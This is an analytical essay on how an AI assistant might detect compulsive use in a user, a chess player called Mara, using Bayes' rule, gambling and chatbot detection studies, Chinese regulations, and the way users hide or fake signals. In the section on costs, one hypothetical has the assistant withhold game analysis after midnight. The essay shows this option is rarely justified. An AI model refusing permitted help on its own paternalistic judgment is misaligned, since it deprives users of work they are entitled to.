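Suppose someone loses $20 on a coin flip and doubles the stake after every loss, so that one win would recover everything. After five losses in a row they are down $620, and they have to bet $640 to finish $20 ahead. A person who simply enjoys gambling could treat the first $20 as the price of an evening out. Someone chasing losses is making bets they would never have considered at the start of the evening, and only the amount they have lost has changed. Gambling companies can see this pattern in their customers' accounts.

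Chasing can have other causes. Some people believe a win is due after a run of losses, and might stop if someone explained that the odds haven't changed. A single night of chasing may be temptation. Coming back on other days to get even, despite knowing how this ended before, is stronger evidence of compulsion.

Chess players can chase lost rating points. If Mara nearly always starts another game after a loss but often stops after a win, she may be playing to undo the loss. This is much weaker evidence of compulsion than chasing lost money, because losing rating points does little harm and every competitive player wants to regain them.

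### What the activity displaces

Every hour of chess takes time from something else, so displacement is evidence of compulsion only if the person loses something that matters to them. In Xie's study, 75 of the 81 patients were preoccupied with social media, and the same number had given up other activities for it. Among the regular users, 32 were preoccupied but only 13 had given up other activities. The likelihood ratio is 2.3 for preoccupation and 5.8 for giving up other activities, which supports Charlton's decision to separate thinking about an activity from letting it crowd out others.

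The 5.8 is partly circular, because the patients had to be giving social media priority over other interests to be diagnosed. *Diagnostic Contribution of the DSM-5 Criteria for Internet Gaming Disorder* has the same problem. Among the Chinese adolescents it studied, giving up other activities raised the probability of meeting the criteria for the disorder from 2% to 50%, but that is one of the nine criteria.

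A German survey shows how large this effect can be. In *Predictive power of the DSM-5 criteria for internet use disorder*, Bottel, Brand and colleagues (2023) analyzed 37,008 people's answers to nine questions and classified those who answered "very often" to at least five as having a disorder. Endangering a relationship, job or education was the best predictor of this classification, with a likelihood ratio of about 43, but tolerance, which the Delphi panel thought nearly useless, had a ratio of about 41. Any of the nine answers would predict the classification well, because the researchers based the classification on them.

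Keen players also commonly report that playing displaces some other activities. GamesIndustry.biz reports that in a survey by Charlton and Danforth, half of the players said they weren't getting enough sleep, more than 40% said their social life was suffering, and 35% missed meals to keep playing. It is unlikely that half of them were addicted.

The order of events also matters. If Mara's closest friend moves away in August and she plays more in September, chess didn't displace the friend. She may be filling empty evenings, and Pickard's work on alternatives suggests she might play less if she had company again. An assistant should therefore look for something Mara has said she values, that was still available to her, and that she gave up to play.

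### Pseudoaddiction

People may also ask for more of something because they aren't getting enough of it. Doctors have long had to consider this when patients ask for more opioids, and they have made serious mistakes, both by treating undertreated pain as addiction and by treating addiction as undertreated pain.

*Opioid pseudoaddiction* (Weissman and Haddox, 1989) described a 17-year-old with leukemia, pneumonia and chest wall pain. Slate Star Codex's *Against Against Pseudoaddiction* (2019) quotes an account of the case. The hospital first gave him 5 mg of morphine every four to six hours as needed. After a few days he was asking for doses early and requesting particular opioids, which doctors often associate with addiction. Weissman and Haddox concluded that his pain was undertreated and called his behavior "pseudoaddiction". According to *Looking Back, Moving Forward in Pain Medicine*,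 the behavior stopped when his doctors raised the dose.

Treating such requests as signs of addiction can create a vicious circle. A doctor who suspects addiction holds back the drug, the pain continues, and the patient asks more insistently, which seems to confirm the suspicion. Slate Star Codex points out that people who really needed the drug might also show the behaviors on the usual lists of warning signs.

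Doctors then began to make the opposite mistake. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, and other companies promoted the idea of pseudoaddiction to sell their products. In one class, the teacher said that a patient who seemed addicted was just not getting enough drugs. *At a Crossroads* reports that in the late 1990s, opioid makers misled people into thinking that anyone in severe or long-lasting pain could take these drugs without getting addicted. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found that none of the 224 articles discussing the concept by 2014 had tested it empirically. An epidemic of opioid addiction developed over the same period, though it is hard to say how much this idea contributed.

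Walther Global Palliative Care's *I see little wrong with the term “pseudoaddiction”* defends the original paper and notes that medical journals publish many single-case reports. Weissman and Haddox may well have been right about their patient. The problem was using his case as a general rule, because the rule could explain any result. If a patient calmed down after a larger dose, the rule implied that he had been in pain, and if he kept asking, it implied that the dose was still too small.

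Calming down after a larger dose is also poor evidence of undertreatment, because an addicted patient might calm down too. If 90 in 100 undertreated patients and 80 in 100 addicted patients stopped asking for a while after a larger dose (made-up figures), the patient's calm would favor undertreatment by only about 1.1 to 1. A doctor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the requests, such as an illness known to cause severe pain. The teenager with leukemia had such an illness, but many of the patients doctors later applied the idea to may not have.

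Suppose Mara starts sending four messages about each game instead of one. If the assistant mistakes this for compulsion and gives shorter answers, she may have to ask even more questions. If it wrongly assumes she needs more help and gives longer answers, it could keep her up later. It should first check whether its earlier answers were any good.

### Mara in December

Mara's fourth hour of chess changes almost nothing. She has a tournament in January, and a contented player would also practice more for it.

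In the same week, however, Mara mentions that her sister came to stay. Mara had looked forward to the visit for a month, but on both nights she said goodnight at ten and played in her room until one. If 30 in 100 compulsive players and 10 in 100 others would do something like this over a few months (again, made-up figures), the likelihood ratio is 3. The assistant would also need to find out when her sister goes to bed, because if she is usually asleep by ten, Mara lost sleep by playing but no time with her sister.

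## What the signals prove together

By December the assistant has five pieces of evidence about Mara. She closed two chess accounts, repeatedly broke a rule she still believed in, regretted late nights she had expected to regret, hoped in a calm moment to stop wanting the late games, and left her visiting sister at ten to play. Their likelihood ratios, using the made-up figures so far, are 10, 4.5, 5, 4 and 3. To calculate the probability that she is playing compulsively, the assistant also needs a base rate and a measure of how much the five overlap.

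### Bayes' rule

It is easiest to start with one signal. Suppose 80% of compulsive players show it (its sensitivity) and 95% of other players don't (its specificity). The remaining 5% of other players show it anyway, so the likelihood ratio is 80/5, or 16, which is higher than for anything Mara has done. Bayes' rule says how to update on it:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

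If 2% of players are compulsive, a player who shows this very good signal has only about a 25% chance of being compulsive. The odds start at 2 to 98, and multiplying by 16 gives 32 to 98, which is a probability of 32/130. Of 10,000 players, 200 are compulsive and 160 of them show the signal, but so do 490 of the other 9,800.

With a base rate of 0.15%, 15 of the 10,000 are compulsive. Twelve of them show the signal, along with about 499 others, so about 2.3% of those who show the signal are compulsive.

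| | Base rate of 2% | Base rate of 0.15% |
|---|---|---|
| After one signal | 25% | 2.3% |
| After two independent signals | 84% | 28% |

The second row assumes that the signals are independent within each group. Compulsive players who show the first signal must be just as likely to show the second as compulsive players who don't, and the same must hold among players who are not compulsive.

It's unclear which base rate applies to Mara. The rate among people who play chess for three hours every night is probably higher than the rate among everyone who uses the assistant. But if the assistant starts from the higher rate because of her hours, it can't also count those hours as a signal.

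The assistant also has to count the signals it looked for and didn't find. Suppose it checks for 20 independent signals, each of which 5% of ordinary players show. About 64% of ordinary players will show at least one, and 26% will show at least two. Finding two signals out of 20 is therefore much weaker evidence than finding the only two it checked for. If each signal has a sensitivity of 80%, each missing one has a likelihood ratio of 20/95, or 0.21, so a few missing signals would cancel out the two it found.

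### Signals that share a cause

Suppose the two signals are the messages "I can't stop playing" and "I'm wasting my life on this". A contented player might write both on the same gloomy evening and neither during the rest of the year. If half of the ordinary players who send the first message also send the second, then 2.5% of ordinary players send both, compared with 0.25% if the messages were independent. If 64% of compulsive players still send both (80% of 80%), the two messages together have a likelihood ratio of 64/2.5, or about 26, compared with 256 for independent signals. At a base rate of 2%, the second message then raises the probability of compulsion only from 25% to 34%, whereas an independent signal would raise it to 84%.

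Mara's signals come from different months, so one bad evening can't explain them. But several of them may all result from her disapproval of her late games. Someone who disapproves will tend to set a bedtime, regret missing it, and say in the afternoon that she wishes she didn't want to play. Wanting to play while disapproving had a likelihood ratio of 4, so at a base rate of 2%, about 7.5% of the players who feel this way are compulsive. Messages that show only that Mara disapproves can't raise the assistant's estimate above 7.5%, however many there are. To raise it further, the assistant needs evidence about how much control she has over her playing.

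Her closed accounts and her sister's visit provide some evidence, but they also overlap with the other signals, since a player with a strong habit and a slightly weak will might do all five things.

If Mara's five signals were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to 2,700. But if the closed accounts keep their ratio of 10 and each of the other four signals has a ratio of only 1.5 once the assistant knows about the accounts, the combined ratio is about 51.

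| | Base rate of 2% | Base rate of 0.15% |
|---|---|---|
| Signals independent (ratio of 2,700) | 98% | 80% |
| Signals overlap (ratio of 51) | 51% | 7% |

The evidence is the same in all four cells. An assistant that reported "98%" would mostly be reporting its assumption of independence, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong.

### Gambling accounts

Online gambling is the best-tested case, because gambling companies record every bet and some players also report whether they have a problem. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, used a European online casino's records on 1,287 players who had answered a nine-question screening test in the site's responsible gambling section. Suspiciously many had given the most extreme answer to every question, so the researchers removed people who had answered too quickly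 to have read them. Of the remaining 945 players, 248 (26%) scored as probable problem gamblers.

The researchers then trained two machine learning models to predict the test result from the previous 30 days of play. The most useful features included age, the amounts players deposited and bet, losses per day and per session, deposits per session, how often a session ended with the account nearly empty, and breaks from play.

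Problem gamblers bet less than the others over the month, an average of €3,253 against €7,032, probably because 46% of them had taken a break, compared with 12% of the others. On days when they did gamble, they lost an average of €68, while the others gained €4. A company that looked only for its biggest bettors would have missed many of the problem gamblers. Taking a break has a likelihood ratio of about 3.8, which fits the earlier argument that attempts to stop are more informative than the amount of use.

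The better model had an area under the curve of 0.729 on players it had not seen in training. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen problem gambler a higher risk score than a randomly chosen other player, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This performance is well short of the 80% and 95% in the example above, although Auer and Griffiths describe it as high accuracy. They don't report errors at any particular cut-off. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that leaves 95% of the other players unflagged would flag only about 22% of the problem gamblers, giving a likelihood ratio of about 4.3.

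With that ratio, around 60% of the players the model flagged in this sample would be problem gamblers. But the players in this sample had sought out a test of their gambling. At a base rate of 2%, about 8% of flagged players would be problem gamblers.

*Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether gamblers' play could predict self-exclusion, which means blocking oneself from a gambling site for a chosen period. The study used the late-2020 play of 25,720 players in Austria, Germany, Spain, Poland, Sweden and Slovenia to predict who would self-exclude in January 2021. Only 414 (1.6%) did.

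Players were more likely to self-exclude if they had often changed their limits or excluded themselves before, used several payment methods, made many deposits per session, or played many types of games. Once the researchers accounted for these behaviors, the amount of money a player bet, lost or deposited added nothing to the prediction in five of the six countries. They also ran a fairly demanding test, training models on five countries and predicting self-exclusion in the sixth. The best area under the curve for each country ranged from 0.668 in Spain to 0.787 in Austria.

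Their data also contain a real example of Bayes' rule. Of the 204 players who had self-excluded in the previous 30 days, 26 (12.7%) did so again in January, compared with 1.5% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is about 9, close to the invented 10 for Mara's closed accounts. Even with a ratio that high, about seven out of eight players with this signal did not self-exclude in January. The signal also missed 388 of the 414 players who self-excluded that month, a sensitivity of 6%. Strong signals are often rare, so an assistant that waited for one would miss most of the people it was looking for.

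Self-exclusion is an imperfect proxy for compulsion, as Hopfgartner and colleagues acknowledge. *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling* (Catania and Griffiths, 2021) examined 7,732 British customers of the gambling company Unibet who had excluded themselves for six months. Half had registered less than a week before excluding themselves, and 19% had been active for under 24 hours. The paper also cites a survey in which 26.3% of self-excluders said they did it because they were annoyed with the company. Many problem gamblers, on the other hand, never self-exclude.

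A short history on one site doesn't prove that a player has no problem. Someone who has lost control on three other sites might register with Unibet, recognize the feeling, and self-exclude the same day. Unibet's records for that person would look just like those for a customer who self-excluded because they disliked the website. A model that predicts self-exclusion well may therefore be predicting a mixture of compulsion, good sense and irritation.

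### Detection by chatbot companies

Chatbot companies have less evidence than casinos because a transcript contains no deposits or losses. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company's guidelines are meant to distinguish healthy engagement from, for example, an exclusive attachment at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations.

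OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives no new estimate but reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the share is still 0.15%, that is about 1.35 million people.

This figure, the source of the lower base rate above, is a rough substitute. It measures attachment rather than compulsion, and it has little to do with Mara, who is attached to chess. If the 0.15% is just the share of users that OpenAI's detector flagged, it includes false positives and leaves out attached users the detector missed. A detector with 95% specificity would flag about 5% of users even if nobody were attached. To flag only 0.15%, a detector needs a specificity of at least about 99.8%, and the easiest way to achieve that is to flag only blatant cases.

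OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, as with tests for rare diseases.

An assistant that detects compulsion also has to decide how to respond, and experts can disagree about the right response even when they agree that a conversation is worrying. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's responses to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

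OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already studied emotional use of ChatGPT in more detail. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence and "problematic use", which includes potentially compulsive patterns. The study focused on heavy users of voice mode. Among about 6,000 of them, most rarely or never triggered most of the labels, while a small number triggered them in over half of their conversations.

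The researchers also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies. For around 400 people, they could compare survey answers with labels, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the labels more often. This suggests that the labels at least partly reflect attachment. It doesn't test whether they detect compulsion, since someone can consider ChatGPT a friend and still be in full control of their use.

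Another problem is that one version of the method counted a conversation as positive if any single message was, which Phang and colleagues say can bias the results toward false positives. If a label is wrongly applied to 1% of messages, it will be wrongly applied to about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. The heaviest users would then look the most troubled even if they were no different from anyone else. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this.

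*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the accompanying trial, in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it longer ended up more emotionally dependent and had more problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and the topics of conversation. Participants decided how much longer than five minutes to talk, so growing dependence may have led to longer use, or something else may have caused both.

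The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and few participants came close to having a problem. The average score for problematic use after the first week was 1.20, on a scale where 1 is the lowest score. The study is reasonable evidence that longer use is associated with dependence, but these averages don't show how many heavy users are *not* dependent, which is needed to build a detector.

### China's rules

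China now requires some companies to watch for signs of trouble in their users. Five government departments issued rules on human-like AI services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction (Article 2, in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, 2026). According to Xinhua (2026), they exclude task-oriented services such as work assistance and education. The rules would probably apply to a companion character that chatted with Mara every night, but not to an assistant that analyzes her endgames.

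Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the rules partly to Chinese policy discussions of an American lawsuit against Character.AI. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body had also listed addiction to and dependence on human-like AI among the technology's risks.

The draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published for comment in December included a duty to assess how dependent users were on a service. They also called for an alert after two hours of continuous use, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) reports. The alert is based only on time, so it treats contented and compulsive users alike. Assessing dependence requires a judgment about each user, which raises the same difficulties that casinos and OpenAI have faced. A test with 95% specificity would wrongly classify 50,000 of every million non-dependent users as dependent.

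Article 13 of the final rules requires providers to promptly identify and respond to security risks that users face, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Xinhua summarizes the providers' duties as detecting emotional distress, intervening in crises, limiting excessive use and protecting users' data. A provider could do all of this without learning whether a user endorses the time they spend. Distress is also different from compulsion, because a user can be calm but unable to stop, or miserable but in full control.

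### What each error costs

How likely a compulsion must be before an assistant intervenes depends on the intervention. If the assistant treats an endorsed preference as a compulsion, it may insult Mara, spoil something she loves, or refuse help she is entitled to. If it misses a compulsion, it keeps helping her stay up on nights when she wishes she could stop.

Suppose a response does B points of good if Mara is compulsive and C points of harm if she isn't. It is better than doing nothing if the probability of compulsion is above

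C / (B + C)

A mild response therefore needs much less evidence than a drastic one. The table gives made-up values for three responses. The last column shows when each is the best of the four options, which is a stricter test than being better than doing nothing.

| Response | If she is compulsive | If she is not | Best when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze the game as usual | 0 | 0 | Below 9% |
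| Also ask how she feels about the late nights | +10 | −1 | 9–44% |
| Also suggest a way to stop earlier | +15 | −5 | 44–94% |
| Withhold the analysis after midnight | +20 | −80 | Above 94% |

For example, a suggestion is better than doing nothing once the probability of compulsion passes 25%. But between 25% and 44%, a question is better than a suggestion because it does two thirds as much good and only a fifth as much harm.

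Small harms add up when an assistant has many users. Suppose 0.15% of an assistant's 900 million weekly users were compulsive, and it asked a question every time it saw the signal with a likelihood ratio of 16. It would reach about 1.1 million compulsive users and needlessly question about 45 million others. Using the values in the table, the question would do about 11 million points of good and 45 million of harm. Asking only users who had shown two independent signals would do more good than harm, since 28% of them would be compulsive.

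The harm from a mistake also varies between activities. A gambler whose compulsion goes unnoticed can lose their savings in a night, so a casino has good reason to ask users about compulsion when it is less likely than a chess assistant would require. The casino also has stronger grounds for a drastic step, because blocking a bet prevents the loss, at least on that site.

Withholding analysis from Mara would probably prevent very little, because she could run the game through a free chess engine or skip the analysis and start another game. If withholding did no more good than a suggestion (+15), it would not be the best response at any probability of compulsion below 100%, because it does much more harm when the assistant is wrong. The case for withholding therefore depends more on whether it works than on how sure the assistant is.

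Of the four probabilities for Mara, the lowest, 7%, is just below the 9% threshold for asking a question. A suggestion is the best option at 51% and 80%, and withholding is best at 98% if it works, as the table generously assumes. If a tactful question did a contented player half the assumed harm, the threshold for asking would drop to 5%. A question would then be worth asking at all four probabilities, even though the assistant can't tell which is right.

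## How signals change once the assistant acts on them

Suppose the assistant starts asking Mara about her late nights whenever she mentions a failed attempt to stop. She then has a reason to choose her words, and the likelihood ratios given so far may no longer hold, because they describe what people say and do when the assistant doesn't act on it.

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) quotes the original 1975 version, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

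### When hiding pays

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own more books. A school could use this to choose pupils, but parents who knew about it could buy books that nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant can then change what Jury sees, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will turn a rejection into an acceptance only if the change costs less than 2.

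If Jury knows the costs, it can allow for them. Suppose a school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 40 books to every family. If the school requires 100 books, every family with more than 60 will buy enough to qualify. If it requires 140, only families with more than 100 will, which is almost exactly the group the school wanted. But a family with 110 books now has to buy 30 it doesn't need.

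*Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) mentions a similar rule of thumb, the belief that doctors should double the amount patients say they drink. This may be about right on average, but a patient who admits to all ten drinks gets treated as if they had twenty. An assistant that assumed everyone was hiding failed attempts would be unfair to candid users in the same way.

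Finding the best rule can also be very hard. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some simple cost functions, but proved that no efficient method comes close to the best rule in general, unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, it is intractable to find even a "locally" best rule, meaning one that no small change would improve.

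Mara can easily hide a failed attempt by leaving out a sentence. She gains a lot by doing so if the assistant would otherwise have refused to analyze her game. If it would have asked a tactful question instead, she gains little and may even lose something, because part of her wants help. Unlike Contestant, who has one consistent aim, Mara may want to be stopped when she writes at lunch and left alone when she writes at midnight.

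### What concealment does to the evidence

Return to the signal that 80% of compulsive players and 5% of other players show, and suppose it is mentioning a failed attempt to cut down. Half of the compulsive players who used to mention one now keep quiet. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 8. With 10,000 players and a base rate of 2%, Bayes' rule gives these results:

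| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive players who mention an attempt | 160 | 80 |
| Other players who mention one | 490 | 490 |
| Chance that someone who mentions one is compulsive | 25% | 14% |
| Chance that someone who doesn't is compulsive | 0.4% | 1.3% |

An assistant that didn't notice the change would still estimate 25%. It would also treat silence as stronger evidence against compulsion than it now is, because the share of silent players who are compulsive has tripled.

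The ratio halves only because the other players carry on as before. If half of those who show the signal began hiding it too, the ratio would still be 40/2.5 = 16, although the assistant would miss just as many compulsive players. So the change in the ratio depends on whether compulsive players hide the signal more than other players do.

A survey of French airline pilots suggests that people with a problem are more likely to hide signs of it when revealing them has consequences. Pilots must pass a medical examination every year, and they can lose their certificate because of anxiety or depression. *Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous survey of 1,220 pilots, 28.3% of whom said they had kept psychological symptoms from the examiner for fear of losing their certificate. Among those who answered the question, 68% of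 pilots whose scores indicated an anxiety disorder had done so, compared with 27% of those without symptoms of anxiety. If compulsive chess players hid failed attempts at the first rate and other players at the second, the ratio of 16 would fall to about 7. Pilots have a stronger reason to hide symptoms, though, because their careers are at stake, whereas Mara would only be avoiding an awkward question.

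Patients with less to lose also withhold information. Levy and colleagues surveyed two online samples totaling 4,510 American adults, asking whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things, such as that they didn't exercise or disagreed with the advice. In one sample, 81.1% had withheld at least one, compared with 61.4% in the other, whose members were older. These are lifetime figures, so they don't show how often patients hide something at a given visit. People in worse health were somewhat more likely to have withheld something.

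The most common reason was not wanting to be judged or lectured, which people gave for 82% of the relevant omissions in the first sample and 64% in the second. About a third of the time, they said they didn't want to have to make a difficult change. Both reasons could apply to Mara.

### Professing, exaggerating and speaking for someone else

Users can also say they endorse something when they don't. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 compulsive players and 65 of 100 others said in a calm moment that they approved of their playing, a ratio of 0.31. If another 40 compulsive players learned to say "I love these late nights" to avoid questions, the ratio would be 60/65, or 0.92, and stated approval would barely help the assistant tell the two groups apart.

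Some people have the opposite incentive and exaggerate. Mara might want an excuse for a missed deadline, or stricter reminders than the assistant would otherwise give. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people underreported owning one by 16% so they would seem less wealthy.

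If exaggeration raised the share of non-compulsive players who mention a failed attempt from 5% to 10%, the likelihood ratio would again fall from 16 to 8. The assistant would then wrongly flag another 490 non-compulsive players, whereas concealment would make it miss another 80 compulsive ones.

Sometimes someone other than the user produces the signal. A controlling partner who resents the time Mara spends with her chess friends could pressure her into telling the assistant that she is addicted, or write the messages himself. If the assistant then discouraged her from playing, it would help him isolate her. It also couldn't count on her to explain what was happening. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) found that about 42% of participants who had been abused had at some point avoided telling a clinician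 about it.

Catching Mara in a lie wouldn't settle much, since gaming disorder experts rated deception among the least useful criteria.

If the company that runs the assistant earns money from use, it has a financial reason to misread heavy use as endorsed. It could do so without falsifying anything, because it chooses the base rate and the threshold for responding. In the earlier example, asking Mara a question was worth +10 if she is compulsive and −1 if she isn't, so the assistant should ask when the probability of compulsion is above 9%. If the company also subtracted 5 points for lost revenue every time the assistant asked, that threshold would rise to 55%.

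### Which signals are hard to fake

Björkegren and colleagues measured how hard different behaviors are to fake. They gave 1,557 people in Kenya an app that recorded how they used their phones, as some lenders' apps do to decide who gets a loan. In some weeks, the app paid people to change one behavior, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call. The more a behavior changed for a given payment, the easier it was to manipulate.

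Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier than incoming, which depends on other people. Complex patterns, such as how much call length varied, were harder to manipulate than simple averages.

In other weeks, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they had, for example, a high income. When the researchers disclosed the rule behind the guess, standard methods lost about 23% of their accuracy, while a method that gave less weight to easily faked behavior lost about 8%. But the guesses weren't very good to begin with, since one standard model of phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income.

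A robust rule is also less accurate than the standard one if nobody cheats. In one of the researchers' simulations, the standard rule had an average error of 0.27 when people behaved naturally and nearly 4,000 when they responded to it. The robust rule had average errors of 9.2 and 1.9, respectively.

Nobody has measured these costs for Mara's signals, but the Kenyan results suggest a rough order, from hardest to easiest:

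| Signal | What a contented player would have to do to fake it |
|---|---|
| Closing her accounts | Lose a rating that took years to earn |
| Leaving her sister to play | Give up an evening with someone she wanted to see |
| Escalation | Play more hours than she wants to |
| Foreseen and repeated regret | Write matching messages at night and the next day, several times |
| Breaking a rule she still believes in | Announce a rule, then play late as she would anyway |
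| Disapproving of her desire in a calm moment | Write one sentence |

The sister's visit had a likelihood ratio of 3, the lowest of Mara's five signals, but it may keep more of its value as evidence than the broken rule (4.5) once users know what the assistant looks for. Escalation is fairly hard to fake but was already weak evidence.

This order holds only if the assistant can check what happened. If it has only Mara's word, she can falsely claim in one sentence to have closed an account. The order also applies only to faking a signal. Hiding a signal at the top of the table takes no more effort than hiding one at the bottom, unless the assistant has another source of information.

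### Two attempts to act on a signal

In 2012, Instagram stopped showing search results for some tags used to promote eating disorders, and added warnings to others. A team led by Stevie Chancellor studied 2.5 million posts promoting eating disorders from 2011 to 2014. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), people largely stopped using the banned tags and switched to altered spellings, creating about 40 variants of each of the 17 restricted tags. Posts with the new tags got 15–30% more likes and comments, and more often discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts.

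The restrictions didn't necessarily make anyone worse. The people who learned the new spellings may already have been the most committed, which would also explain why their posts were more troubled and got more attention. Doing nothing also has risks. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok, and found that weaker moderation allowed echo chambers that amplified pro-anorexia messages. The Instagram study is better evidence of what happened to the signal than of whether the restrictions did harm. A company that counted only the original tags would have thought the problem was disappearing.

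China's limits on gaming are a less certain parallel. From November 2019, people under 18 could play online games for only an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analyzed seven billion hours of play over the 11 weeks before and after the change. Heavy play, defined as more than four hours a day, six days a week, accounted for 0.77% of players' weekly records before the limits and 0.88% afterwards. Several countries without such limits had larger increases, so the researchers don't think the policy backfired.

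Zendle and colleagues suggest that minors may have got around the age checks, or that some smaller companies didn't enforce the limits. They couldn't test either explanation, and their data didn't include players' ages. This is a serious gap because the gaming company Tencent reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playtime on its games in China. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in the study and all of them had stopped, the 0.77% would have fallen only to about 0.72%. The policy could therefore have ended all heavy play by minors without producing a noticeable drop.

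### Steering an algorithm on purpose

Strategic behavior can also help people get what they want on reflection. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) studies users who deliberately change what they engage with to steer an algorithm. In this model, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective systems, a user's impulses determine how long they stay. But the reflective system decides whether to engage with each item the algorithm recommends, and the algorithm optimizes only for engagement.

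Suppose a video site can show Mara endgame lessons, which are worth 10 to her and hold her attention for 15 minutes, or compilations of blunders, which are worth 8 and hold it for 30. If she watches everything, the algorithm gets more viewing time by showing her compilations. To make lessons the better choice for the algorithm, she has to turn down more than half of the compilations, even though she would enjoy them.

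Each refusal costs her something now and improves her recommendations only later. If most other users prefer the compilations, the algorithm will take longer to learn that she is different, and in Shirali's model she should refuse only if

H > b / (b − a)

where H is roughly how many recommendations ahead she takes into account, b is the value of a lesson, and a is the value of a compilation. Here she has to look more than 10/(10 − 8), or 5, recommendations ahead. If a compilation were worth 9.5, she would have to look more than 20 ahead. A user who is less farsighted watches whatever the algorithm prefers to show.

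Shirali also finds that a button for expressing disinterest makes this easier, even if clicking it is a slight nuisance. If a click lowers Mara's payoff by 0.5, she has to look only 3.25 recommendations ahead instead of 5. She can watch some compilations and still signal that she would rather have lessons.

The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm can work out their strategies. It also assumes that the reflective system fully controls whether to engage, which someone acting compulsively may not be able to do. Still, it is useful because it shows that users can act strategically without trying to mislead. Mara refuses compilations because they tempt her, though an observer who took her refusals at face value would conclude that they don't. If at lunch she exaggerates her trouble with chess so that the assistant will be firmer at midnight, her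 words are inaccurate, but she is using them to get something she endorses.

### Remedies

Companies often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming, but Hardt and colleagues point out that rules can leak and that people can often infer them from the results. Mara would probably notice within a week which remarks prompt the assistant to ask about her sleep.

A better approach is to keep the consequences mild. In Frankel and Kartik's model, people distort their behavior more when more depends on it, and some people are better at this than others. Suppose Mara would naturally mention six regretted nights a month, and another player would mention three. If the assistant reacts strongly, Mara hides four of hers and the other player hides none, so the assistant hears about two from Mara and three from the other player, and worries about the wrong person. If it reacts half as strongly and Mara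 hides only two, it hears about four from her and three from the other player, so Mara's count is again the higher one.

Frankel and Kartik prove that a decision-maker who wants accurate results should commit to giving such data less weight than seems justified. In one of their examples, someone who keeps adjusting a rule until it fits the data ends up giving the data a weight of 0.7. A weight of 0.6 gives more accurate results overall, even though the data people produce under that rule would justify 0.75. An assistant that makes this commitment will sometimes have to hold back despite good evidence that Mara needs firm help. This matters little for a question about her evenings, because asking is the best response both at 25% and at the 14% that remains after the concealment described above.

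Rules that Mara sets in advance avoid much of the problem. If she asks at lunch for one reminder after eleven on work nights, the assistant can give it without judging whether she is compulsive, so she has no judgment to influence. To keep her from canceling the rule at midnight, changes could take effect the next day, as they did in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment. That delay would be annoying on a night when she had a good reason to stay up. A bigger drawback is that many people who would benefit from a commitment device never ask for one. A controlling partner could also dictate the rule.

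The assistant could show Mara what it has concluded and let her correct it. This would catch mistakes such as taking a joke about being addicted literally. But the list would also show her what to hide, and the losses in the Kenyan experiment give some idea of how much could be lost if she did. Her partner might read the list too. And if she can delete entries, she may do so at one in the morning. The assistant could record the time of each correction and ask her about it in the afternoon, though it would sometimes question a correction that she meant.

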